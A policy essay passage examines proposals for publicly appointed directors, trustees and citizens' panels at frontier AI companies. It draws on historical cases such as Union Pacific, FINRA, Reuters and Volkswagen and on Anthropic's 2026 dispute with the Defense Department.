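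Neither plan became law. In 1980, Representative Benjamin Rosenthal and seventeen colleagues introduced a Corporate Democracy Act to set minimum governance standards for about 800 of the largest companies (*Case for Corporate Democracy*, Regulation, 1980), but Congress didn't pass it.

The Nation's *To Guarantee Corporate Responsibility, Open the Boardroom Door* contains a simpler version. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would license professional public directors and assign one to every substantial listed company. Each director would move to another board after three years to avoid growing too comfortable. A levy of perhaps 0.1 percent of each company's revenue would pay for them. A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million a year, far more than one director and her staff would need.

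### Public seats at AI companies

*First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, calls for a majority of directors at frontier AI companies to be publicly appointed or democratically elected. These directors couldn't return to work at any major technology company afterwards. At Anthropic, a majority would be four of the seven seats, so the Trust and the founders would have to share the other three. The plan doesn't specify who would vote or make the appointments, although the directors' independence would depend largely on that.

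Senator Bernie Sanders's more detailed proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give a public fund half the equity of AI companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts. The fund's managers would name directors to the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a free-market think tank.

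Hajdari (2026) reports that Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders to discuss the idea. Altman, Sanders and Donald Trump all want the public to have a stake in AI, but they disagree about its size. However, the public could own shares and collect dividends without having board seats or any say over a release.

### Which public, and whose director?

Members of the public may want opposite things from the same AI company. One may be a translator who could lose her job to AI, and another a patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover. Nader, Green and Seligman thought nobody could design a formula that gave every affected group a seat and the right weight. They also feared that a representative of consumers or workers would argue for her own group and neglect everything else. Their solution was to give each of nine directors a different subject to oversee, but the same disagreements would then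 arise among the directors.

Stone's answer was to concentrate on conduct that nearly everyone, including well-informed business people, would condemn, such as selling a drug with terrible side effects. This works well for some decisions about AI, since hardly anyone wants a company to help a terrorist make a virus. People agree far less about how fast companies should automate office work. A public director whose job was to prevent catastrophes could reasonably claim to act for almost everybody, but one who had to represent the public on every question would have to decide for herself whose views to go against when people disagreed.

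Public directors would also face a legal difficulty. In Delaware, directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, no matter who chose them, and even at a public benefit corporation they can't disregard investors' interests. According to the American Action Forum, Sanders's bill would override this by requiring the fund's directors to pursue the fund's goals even against the company's financial interests. Shareholders couldn't sue them, or other directors who agreed with them, for doing so. The think tank objects that this would remove an ordinary protection against bad directors. The objection has merit, because immunity would leave public directors answerable mainly to whoever appointed them.

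There are less drastic solutions. OpenAI Group's directors must already consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, so a public director would have no conflict of duties there. Companies could also put the public's representatives on the Trust or the Foundation, whose members already have a duty to the mission.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, since a director normally can't tell outsiders what she learns in the boardroom. The Nation's public directors would have to report serious risks of harm to regulators, but could otherwise be forbidden to reveal confidential information. That seems a sensible compromise for dangerous test results, though it would also make managers more careful about what they told these directors.

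### One vote against the rest

In 1971 General Motors appointed Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader, as its first black director. At that year's annual meeting, he supported a proposal from the Episcopal Church that the company leave South Africa. According to *Taming the Giant Corporation*, no GM director had spoken against management at an annual meeting before. The proposal failed, and GM stayed in South Africa until 1986. Sullivan had no allies on the board, but according to the book, he helped increase the number of black employees in training to become GM executives.

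Other directors can also bypass a public director by settling matters before the meeting or leaving them to a committee she isn't on. Nader, Green and Seligman found that about two-thirds of the 200 largest companies had given many of the board's powers to an executive committee on which managers held at least half the seats. They also warned that a majority of privately elected directors might exclude federally appointed ones from critical decisions.

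Stone thought public directors would be worthwhile even if they achieved little, because they would serve as "a more obtrusive, nagging reminder of these companies' obligations to society" (quoted in Hirschtick). That is a modest benefit for a new federal commission. His better argument was that a director with staff, a hotline and access to the company's papers can discover a problem even if she can't outvote anyone, and managers who know this may avoid creating one.

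One public member would have much more influence on the Trust, which has five votes, than on the Foundation's board, which has eleven. On the Trust, that member would decide any question that split the other four evenly. But if four public directors replaced four of the nine Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board, they and the two who serve only the Foundation would have six of the eleven votes. Those six could then replace the Group's directors without the agreement of anyone who sits on both boards.

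### What German workers' seats can show

Germany has tested minority seats on a large scale, though for workers rather than the general public. For decades, German law gave workers in many companies a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform abolished this requirement for stock corporations founded after August 1994, mainly smaller ones. Corporations founded earlier had to keep their worker directors.

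*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for a reason unrelated to how well they were managed. The study compared companies founded before and after the reform. It also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed, to check whether something else about 1994 explained the results.

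Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no effect on wages, even in companies with particularly flexible pay, and did not increase workers' share of the company's income. But they estimate that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more capital, such as buildings and machinery, in the long run. Critics of shared boards had predicted the opposite, because owners might not invest if workers could claim the returns.

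The study is good evidence that a minority of outsiders on a board need not deter investors, but it also suggests that such a minority may achieve little. Workers have advantages over the public because they elect their own representatives, know the business from inside and can strike. If their directors still didn't raise wages, which most workers care about, a lone public director might not delay a profitable release either. But worker directors may have preferred secure jobs and new equipment to higher pay. The extra investment is consistent with that, though the study doesn't establish what they wanted.

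The comparison can't show whether public directors would make AI safer. Jäger and colleagues measured pay and investment, not accidents or dangerous products. Workers usually gain when their company grows, so their directors have a reason to support expansion that directors appointed to prevent catastrophe might not have. And the German reform only allowed a comparison of boards where workers held a third of the seats with boards where they held none, so it provides little evidence about the majority El-Sayed proposes.

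### Who counts as public?

If a company or its industry can choose the public's representatives, it may choose people much like itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, has been accused of this since its creation in 2007. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public governors than industry governors. This rule goes back to a scandal in the 1990s, when brokers kept trading costs artificially high and FINRA's predecessor knew but did not act.

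FINRA's board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The public governors hold half of the 22 seats, so they need another governor's vote to win a majority. The board appoints them from candidates proposed by its own nominating committee. They can't have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory body, but they may have worked for one in the past. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC's trading division.

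In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards objected to five of the 13 public governors on an earlier board. Their main example was William Heyman, the chair. He first joined the predecessor's board as an industry governor and was later reclassified as "non-industry" and then as public, although he worked for the same insurance group throughout. He was also a director of a bank that owned a brokerage firm that FINRA supervised. He had served as a governor for about 14 years, despite a limit of two three-year terms.

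The critics documented ties but not votes, so they didn't show that Heyman or anyone else had put brokers ahead of investors. People who have worked in a business also know how it hides its mistakes. Edwards is a law professor, but Stoltmann then led an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. Both wanted that association to be among the groups suggesting public governors. A group outside the industry can still have its own interests.

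FINRA's experience would matter for any public seat at an AI company, because many people who understand AI have worked for a developer or taken money from one. Banning current jobs, shares and contracts, with a waiting period after each ends, would leave more candidates than banning all past ties, which would exclude most of these people. FINRA's board decided for itself who counted as public, so someone outside the AI company should apply the rule.

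### Outsiders help to choose the Reuters trustees

A company could instead ask respected institutions to help choose its trustees, and the news agency Reuters has a similar arrangement. When Reuters became a listed company in 1984, its owners set up the Founders Share Company to protect its independence and freedom from bias. That company now has 14 to 18 directors, known as trustees, who oversee the same principles at Thomson Reuters, which now owns the agency.

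A nomination committee vets and proposes new trustees, and the trustees' board appoints them. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, the committee includes the trustees' chair and deputy chair, three other trustees whom the chair picks, and two representatives of Thomson Reuters' own board. The chair appoints two more members after consulting the European Court of Human Rights, and press associations also have a role.

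The outsiders can therefore question a candidate but can't impose one. The chair leads the committee and chooses five of its members, and the trustees make the final decision. In January, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that the trustees had chosen an existing trustee, Stephen Toope, as their new chair. This is still more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's trustees face, because the only people they have to consult before choosing a colleague are at the company. But at Thomson Reuters, as at Anthropic, the company has a part in choosing the trustees who oversee it.

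The trustees' power comes from a single Founders Share. Thomson Reuters needs their consent to sell the Reuters news business, and the share gives them extra votes if someone tries to gain control of the company or buy a large stake. In a 2014 interview for The Baron's *Principles and power*, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then the trustees' chair, described an early use of this power that he had heard about from his predecessor. Rupert Murdoch held more than the permitted 15 percent of Reuters. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold.

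The trustees made the opposite choice in 2007, when the Thomson family's company offered to buy Reuters. The trustees' first principle is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. But another is that Reuters must keep its leading position in news, and Ellemann-Jensen argued that it could no longer afford to do that alone. The trustees accepted the takeover after the buyer agreed to apply the principles to the whole merged company and to preserve the Founders Share. The deal was completed in 2008 for about $17 billion, and the Thomson family still owned 55 percent of the merged company in 2014.

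They may have been right, since a bankrupt news agency isn't independent either. Every trustee of an AI company can make the same argument, because revenue pays for safety research and a cautious company can fall behind. Scrutiny by human rights experts and press associations may produce honest and independent trustees, but it doesn't determine how much of a mission they should give up to fund the rest.

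Ellemann-Jensen also admitted that the trustees couldn't act as an ombudsman or a court for a company with 60,000 employees. They meet at least twice a year and, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, see senior managers at meetings and on site visits. That may be enough to block a sale, which happens rarely and in public, but it wouldn't be enough to judge a safety report on each new AI model.

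### Choosing ordinary people by lot

Nader, Green and Seligman also proposed a rule for industries that endanger their neighbors. If three directors, or shareholders with 1 percent of the stock, found that a practice such as releasing toxic waste threatened public health, the people living nearby would vote on whether it could continue. An AI model that helps someone start a pandemic could endanger everybody, and a vote that included everybody would be impractical. A citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, is a substitute for that vote.

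The organizers of a citizens' assembly usually start by inviting several thousand people at random. From those who accept, they draw perhaps 100 whose ages, education and home regions match the population's. The organizers pay the members, who hear from experts and advocates on each side, question them, discuss the matter in small groups and vote. In 2016 Ireland brought together 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider its ban on abortion, among other questions. They recommended lifting the ban, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

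The group has to be fairly large. Suppose 30 percent of the public holds some view. If five people drawn at random sat as trustees, that view would have a majority among them about 16 percent of the time. In a random group of 100, the chance is below one in 10,000. So it makes more sense to have a panel choose or check the trustees than to pick the trustees themselves by lot. The panel could do this in three ways:

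- **Nominate.** The panel decides what qualities the trustees lack, advertises the post and proposes two or three candidates. The sitting trustees must choose one of them.
- **Question.** A new panel meets every year, reads the trustees' report and interviews them. California's civil grand juries do something similar for local government. Their members, whom courts select partly by lot, investigate for a year, and officials must reply to their findings in writing.
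- **Confirm.** The trustees choose a candidate, and the panel can reject her after a public hearing.

Members of the public can judge whether a candidate answers plainly, has money at stake or seems too fond of the company's managers, much as jurors assess witnesses, even if they can't judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was sound. They would also be hard for a company to capture, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be, and they go home when they have finished. For more than five centuries, Venice used several rounds of lots and votes to choose its doge, partly so that no family could arrange the result.

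Members of a panel chosen by lot go home when it ends, which is also a weakness because nobody can then hold them to account for a bad choice. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who weren't on the panel have no good reason to accept its decisions, since they didn't choose its members and might disagree after the same discussions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, replies that an equal chance of selection is a democratic way to share power. Lafont's objection is more serious for a panel that makes the final decision than for one that questions trustees in public, because everyone else can then listen and make up their own minds.

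An organizer who chooses the panel's experts and writes its questions can push members towards an answer, so an AI company shouldn't hire an organizer it can dismiss. People who accept an invitation to join also tend to be more interested in public affairs than people who don't.

A panel that chose trustees on the public's behalf could be drawn from one country or from the whole world. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Such a panel is feasible, since a Global Assembly recruited 100 people around the world by lot in 2021 to discuss climate change. But Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that work on national security, and American officials would probably object to a mostly foreign panel choosing the companies' trustees. A panel of Americans would be easier to set up, but it would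 leave out about 96 percent of the people the companies' missions are meant to benefit.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have already consulted random or representative samples of people, mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers turned the popular statements into a "public constitution" and used it to train a small experimental model. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and somewhat less biased on a standard test.

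Anthropic didn't promise to adopt the public's rules, so it decided how much influence the exercise had. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for its commercial models.

OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said from the start that the results wouldn't be binding. In 2025 it compared its rules for model behavior with the views of more than 1,000 people in various countries, and changed some of the rules that conflicted with those views. Meta also held a forum on AI chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but it didn't have to follow their answers.

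These exercises showed that a company can ask a broad group of people detailed questions about AI at modest cost and get usable answers, but none gave participants a say over directors, trustees or the release of a model.

Governments don't always follow such advice either. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", and then rejected or weakened many of them. A panel with the power to confirm trustees would need that power written into the trust agreement or the charity's by-laws, so that managers couldn't reconsider it after an unwelcome vote.

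### Six questions for the best version of each

The table uses favorable versions of three designs: a public director with her own staff, trustees nominated by outside institutions with different interests, and trustees confirmed by a randomly chosen panel.

| Question | Public director | Outside nominators | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | An independent commission | The trustees, but only from the institutions' list | The trustees, if the panel agrees |
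| Who can remove them? | The commission, for misconduct or neglect | A court, at an institution's request | A later panel, for misconduct or neglect |
| What can they see? | Everything the board sees, plus their own staff's work | Everything the company shows trustees, plus their own staff's work | Trustees see the same; the panel sees only their public record and a summary |
| To whom must they give reasons? | The commission and a regulator | The institutions, every year | A new panel, every year |
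| Who can sue them? | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The institutions, if the agreement names them | The panel's organizer, if the agreement names it |
| What say do affected people have? | Very little, through the commission | Some, if they belong to an institution | Direct for about 100 people, none for the rest |

The public director would know the most and could act before a release. But she depends on a commission that doesn't exist, and only a legislature could impose one on an unwilling company. Outside nominators are the easiest to arrange. Anthropic could give outside groups, such as a scientific academy and a consumer organization, the same right its investors have to enforce the trust agreement. If the two groups disagreed about a trustee, either could still sue her. The Foundation is a charity, so it would need a different arrangement.

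The panel has the best claim to speak for the public but is the least able to judge a confidential test, so it is better suited to choosing trustees than to reviewing their decisions. To fill the Trust's empty fifth seat, several outside institutions could each nominate an AI safety specialist without ties to the company. The trustees would choose one, and a panel would question her in public and vote on her appointment. A national panel of this size typically costs from several hundred thousand to a few million dollars, which Anthropic could easily afford. The new trustee would still have only one of five votes, and the other four trustees would decide a year later whether to renew her term unless the agreement gave that decision to the next panel.

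## Should governments appoint some of the seats?

A citizens' panel can claim to speak for the public because it resembles the public. Elected officials can make the more familiar claim that voters chose them and can vote them out. If a president or a legislature picked one of Anthropic's trustees, Americans who disliked what that trustee did could vote against the officials responsible for the appointment.

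The founders could give trustees power over the company, but not authority to accept a risk on behalf of strangers. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* concedes part of this point, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for AI. A government official may also have practical advantages over a private trustee, such as a security clearance and department staff who can check what managers tell her.

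Much of this is an argument for regulation, though. A government that wants two more months of testing can require it by law, for every company at once and after a public debate. A seat adds early information about one company and a vote on matters that lawmakers did not foresee. Its value depends on whether appointees get the information and use the vote.

### Who would appoint, and for how long?

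The most detailed recent proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, under which a public fund would own half of each large AI company and name some of the company's directors. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, presents the bill as a way for Americans to slow AI down if they need to. According to a summary of the bill, seven commissioners would run the fund. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate commissioners from it, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair, and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

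The summary sets no term for the commissioners and no grounds for removing them. American courts usually presume that whoever appoints an official can dismiss him unless the law provides otherwise, so this gap would favor the president.

The bill could also weaken the Trust, which its supporters may not have intended. American Action Forum explains that the tax would apply to every class of stock, and that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund. If that included Anthropic's single Class T share, the company would have to issue a second one to the fund. The Trust and the government would then each have half the votes for the directors the Trust elects, and neither could elect a director without the other's agreement.

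Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But the Trump administration was considering government stakes in AI companies that same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). A stake doesn't necessarily include a board seat, although Trump's golden share in U.S. Steel lets him appoint a director. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government stakes could lead to nationalization.

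### Four companies with government directors

Governments have put directors on the boards of private companies before, usually after giving those companies money or special privileges.

| Company | Government's seats | Who chose them | Duties beyond an ordinary director's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific Railroad, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | The president | Inspect the line and report to the Secretary of the Interior |
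| Comsat, from 1962 | 3 of 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | None |
| Fannie Mae, until 2004 | 5 of 18 | The president | None |
| Volkswagen, at present | 2 of 20 | The state of Lower Saxony | None, but they may report to the state in confidence |

The government's directors at Union Pacific had the best formal access to information. Congress had lent the railroad large sums to build its part of the first line across the continent. It required the company to put at least one government director on every committee, and barred these directors from owning the company's stock. Meanwhile, the railroad's leading investors were paying themselves through a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier. They charged the railroad roughly twice what the line cost to build, according to American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too*. A congressional committee concluded in 1873 that one contract had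 produced almost $30 million in profit, according to HistoryNet. Seven of the investors managed that contract as trustees, which kept it away from the committees where the government's directors sat.

One government director, the New York congressman James Brooks, took part in the scheme. He acquired Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name while he held the seat, and the House censured him for it in 1873. The public learned of the affair from a newspaper.

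Comsat was a private company that Congress created to run satellite communications. In COMSAT History's oral history *Lee Loevinger*, a former Justice Department official recalls suggesting, when the bill was stuck in the Senate, that the president appoint some of the directors. The seats helped break the deadlock, but the law gave the people who filled them no staff and no separate task. The White House (1975) announced another term for one of them, Frederic Donner, a former chair of General Motors. It is hard to find a major decision at Comsat that the president's directors changed.

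Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, had public directors with close ties to its business. The president appointed five directors for one-year terms and could remove them early only for good cause. The law reserved at least three of those seats for people from homebuilding, mortgage lending and real estate, all industries that gained when Fannie Mae bought more loans. Neither the public directors nor the shareholders' directors caught the accounting misstatements that later forced the company to cut its past profits by $6.3 billion. George W. Bush's administration stopped filling the public seats in 2004, partly because they encouraged investors to believe that the government would rescue the company. Congress abolished the seats in 2008, the same year the government rescued Fannie Mae.

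Lower Saxony's seats at Volkswagen have had the clearest effect. The state has 20 percent of the shareholder votes, and its premier and another minister sit on the supervisory board. Workers elect half of that board, so their representatives and the two ministers form a majority. In 2024 Volkswagen's managers wanted to close German factories. Stephan Weil, the premier at the time, opposed the closures, and in December the company settled for more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030 without immediate closures. Strikes and the union probably mattered more than the two ministers. But the ministers had a clear goal, allies on the board, and voters who would notice if a factory closed.

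They were much less useful against a hidden danger. The state's ministers sat on the board the whole time Volkswagen was installing software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. In 2017 a German newspaper reported that Weil's office had sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal, and that the company had suggested changes. Weil said he had only wanted the company to check the facts.

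A board has to discover that an AI model is unsafe before anyone can object to it, which makes the problem more like Volkswagen's diesel software than a factory closure. To do this, a government director would need technical staff and direct access to test results. Only the government's appointees at Union Pacific had anything like this access, and the investors bypassed them.

### Rewards for friends

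Politicization usually starts with the choice of people. Board seats are often well paid and less conspicuous than cabinet posts, so presidents have used them to reward supporters. In 2000 Bill Clinton put his former adviser Rahm Emanuel on the board of Freddie Mac, a company much like Fannie Mae. The Chicago Tribune later reported that Emanuel earned at least $320,000 there in about 14 months. Bush put a friend from Yale, Victor Ashe, on Fannie Mae's board and later made him ambassador to Poland.

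Such people aren't always unqualified. One of Ronald Reagan's choices for Comsat was a former Washington editor of the conservative magazine National Review, but he was also a television producer who had served on the board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, according to The American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman*. But a director who hopes for another favor from the president has a reason to avoid upsetting him.

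Government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went well beyond patronage in 2025. Since the 2008 rescue, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, has held the powers of their shareholders and boards. William Pulte, Trump's choice to run the agency, took office in March 2025. Within days he removed 14 directors from the two boards and made himself chair of both. He had the legal power to do this, and a supporter could say that an elected government was taking charge of companies that taxpayers had saved. But he then regulated the companies, exercised their owners' rights and led their boards, which made him responsible for correcting his own mistakes as chair.

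### Dismissal for disagreement

In March 2025 Trump also dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute let him remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He didn't accuse either of them of any of these. He told one, Rebecca Slaughter, that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued.

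On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the justices held that the FTC's protection against at-will dismissal violated the separation of powers, and overturned the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, counts roughly two dozen agencies whose leaders the president can now dismiss at will.

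Caruso defends the ruling on democratic grounds, arguing that the old rule had created officials who set policy for millions of people with no meaningful check on their power. Critics make a similar complaint about the Trust. If the president can dismiss a commissioner, voters can punish the president for the commissioner's decisions. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter replied that independence lets commissioners decide on the merits and the facts. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in her dissent, accused the majority of giving the president a power that even the English Crown had lacked.

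Both sides have a point, but only the case for protecting officials from dismissal suits a body that is supposed to give unwelcome warnings. An official whom the president can dismiss at any time is accountable to him for everything, including an honest safety judgment that embarrasses him. Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 20 members whom Trump fired or tried to fire, at 12 of the 17 full-time boards and commissions whose members the law protected from dismissal. After the ruling, he removed the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, as AFRO's *47th president ousts election commission members* reports.

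The Court treated the Federal Reserve as different. On the same day, by five votes to four, it let a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her over Pulte's accusation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that ruling otherwise would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. Congress might try to give an AI body the same status, but it would have to persuade the courts that the body was more like a central bank than the FTC.

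The commissioners in the Sanders bill would be federal officials who vote the government's shares, so the president could probably dismiss them at will. Their replacements could then choose new directors for every large AI company. It is less clear whether the president could dismiss a public director of an ordinary private company. In a 1995 case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, the Supreme Court treated a corporation as part of the government if the government had created it for public purposes and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its board. A company with one or two public seats wouldn't meet that test.

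### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government-appointed director would sit on the board of a company that the government also buys from and regulates. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence of what could go wrong. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

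American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out military use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department accepted this at first, and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

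On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were understandable but that he had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the limits. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the department would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while claiming to need its product for national security.

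Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Agencies with no connection to weapons complied within days, including the Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Pulte's housing agency.

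Hegseth's complaint is serious and resembles the one against unelected trustees. Soldiers answer to elected leaders, and most people would not want a software company to decide which lawful operations they may carry out. In a March 2 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also claimed that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, based on a suggestion that the department could call the company to request exceptions to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the department, arguing that it can't plan with confidence if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

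Judge Rita Lin rejected most of this on August 27. She found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had such access. She also pointed out that on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process and misused a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

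The government won the parallel case, which concerned a different supply chain law, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation a spectacular overreach at the May hearing, dissented.

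On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

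### A government director in February 2026

If one of Anthropic's seven directors had been a presidential appointee that February, she would have known which restrictions Anthropic was prepared to give up while the administration that had appointed her was threatening the company. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have required her to recuse herself, so the public's director would have missed one of the most important decisions the board had faced. If she had stayed and backed the two limits, she could have expected the president to want her removed.

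She might also have done some good. One of the Pentagon's main fears was that Anthropic could switch off a model it had delivered, and a director both sides trusted could have told officials early on that the company had no way to do this. If she had urged the company to accept the department's terms, her supporters could fairly have said that she represented an elected president.

This last argument shows that a government-appointed director who represents "the public" could represent either the policy of whoever won the last election or the lasting interests that the company's mission describes. If Lin is right, the president's mandate didn't allow him to punish a company for its opinions, and a director who helped him do that would not have been serving the public in either sense.

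One vote out of seven would not have changed Anthropic's answer, but the publicly chosen majority that El-Sayed proposes could have. The government did the company a great deal of harm as a customer, without holding any seats. American Action Forum also warns that an AI company could use its government director to win contracts or lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

### Can good rules keep politics out?

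Long, staggered terms prevent a president from replacing everyone at once. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. Without early departures, a president fills two seats in four years and four in eight. An AI body with three government seats and six-year terms would be much easier to take over, because a president could fill two of the three in one term. Staggering doesn't help if the president can dismiss members before their terms end, which *Slaughter* allows at most federal agencies.

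FEC's *Commissioners* explains that no more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members can belong to one party, and that any action takes four votes. But a limit on one party doesn't make a president appoint anyone from the other. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump's press secretary answered no when asked in 2025 whether he would name Democrats to independent commissions. Vacancies can weaken a commission as much as dismissals. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar, 2026) describes how one retirement and one removal left a three-member federal employment board with too few members to decide cases. An AI body would need a rule that let someone else fill a seat that had been vacant for, say, 90 days.

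A legislature could confirm the government's appointees. A public hearing can expose a candidate's conflicts of interest, and the Senate confirmed the directors the president appointed to Comsat's board. But senators often support a president of their own party, and they have no vote on whether the president dismisses someone they confirmed.

**Nomination by several states.** For example, five governors from different parties could take turns nominating a trustee for a single term. The president can't dismiss a state's appointee. But states have their own interests. California wants AI companies to stay there, and Delaware earns much of its revenue from the companies that incorporate under its law. The governors would also have to agree on what to do when one of them left a seat empty.

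One government trustee out of five couldn't impose a party's policy on the Trust. But she would see the Trust's papers, and that access may matter more than her vote.

The most promising arrangement separates the power to choose a trustee from the power to dismiss her. Anthropic could amend the trust agreement so that public officials nominate one trustee for a single six-year term and only a court can remove her, for misconduct or neglect. She would be a private trustee, not a federal official, so *Slaughter* probably wouldn't apply. This arrangement would weaken her accountability to voters, who could punish the officials who chose her but couldn't remove her. A president could also still try to influence her by threatening the company's contracts.

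Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* argues that no federal agency is truly independent any more, and treats the Supreme Court's ruling as an opportunity to stop relying on independent agencies. This seems right for a seat that the president controls, but less so for one that states or a court protect.

### One country's mandate

Even a fully independent director appointed by the US government would have a mandate only from Americans. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The government may have had sound security reasons, but a doctor in Nairobi who lost access had no vote in the matter, and a director appointed by that government would have had little reason to speak for her.

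Volkswagen faces a smaller version of the same conflict. The 2024 agreement kept Lower Saxony's factories open for the time being but ended car production in Dresden, which is in a German state with no minister on the board. Two months later the group closed its Audi factory in Brussels. Weak sales explain much of this, and the ministers may have had nothing to do with it. But their voters live in Lower Saxony, so they had less reason to fight for the factory in Brussels.

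A government could instruct its appointee to give people abroad the same weight as its own citizens, as a trustee with no electorate is already free to do. But if the interests of the two groups conflicted, a politician who gave that instruction would be easy to attack at the next election.

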